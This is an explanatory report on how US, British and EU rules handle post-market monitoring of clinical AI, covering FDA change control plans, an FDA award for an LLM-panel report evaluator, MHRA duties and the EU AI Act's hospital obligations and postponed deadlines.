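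In September 2026, the FDA awarded the company Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop an AI monitor and validate it on a million examinations, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). The monitor is a panel of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports.

### What the rules require

Current rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union call for various forms of monitoring, but none of the main ones described here requires an independent monitor.

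In the United States, a manufacturer can describe future updates to an AI device in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. The plan is optional, covers changes to the device rather than changes in the patients, and leaves the testing to the manufacturer.

The FDA is still considering what more to ask for. In late 2025 it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). By November 2026 it had also received hundreds of comments on generative AI in devices (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority. An agent that writes in patients' records may therefore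 have no federal regulator, even though its errors can affect treatment.

British law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and regulations from 2024 broadened that duty. The MHRA suggests that automated services such as FAMOS may help manufacturers fulfil this duty, because the existing system depends on hospitals sharing data and may not supply enough of it. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) also calls for guidance on continuous monitoring of both clinicians' over-reliance on AI and changes in the AI's performance.

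The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between manufacturers and hospitals. It classes most clinical AI as high-risk, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*. Manufacturers must monitor high-risk systems after sale. Hospitals must monitor how the systems operate, assign people to oversee them, keep logs and report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a study for the European Commission, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their new obligations.

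Hospitals now have more time to prepare. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those products include medical devices such as insulin pumps.

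The closest the Act comes to independent monitoring is the duty to assign human overseers. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that these people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That gives a nurse the authority to overrule the pump, but it doesn't require the nurse to have any evidence besides the pump's own display.
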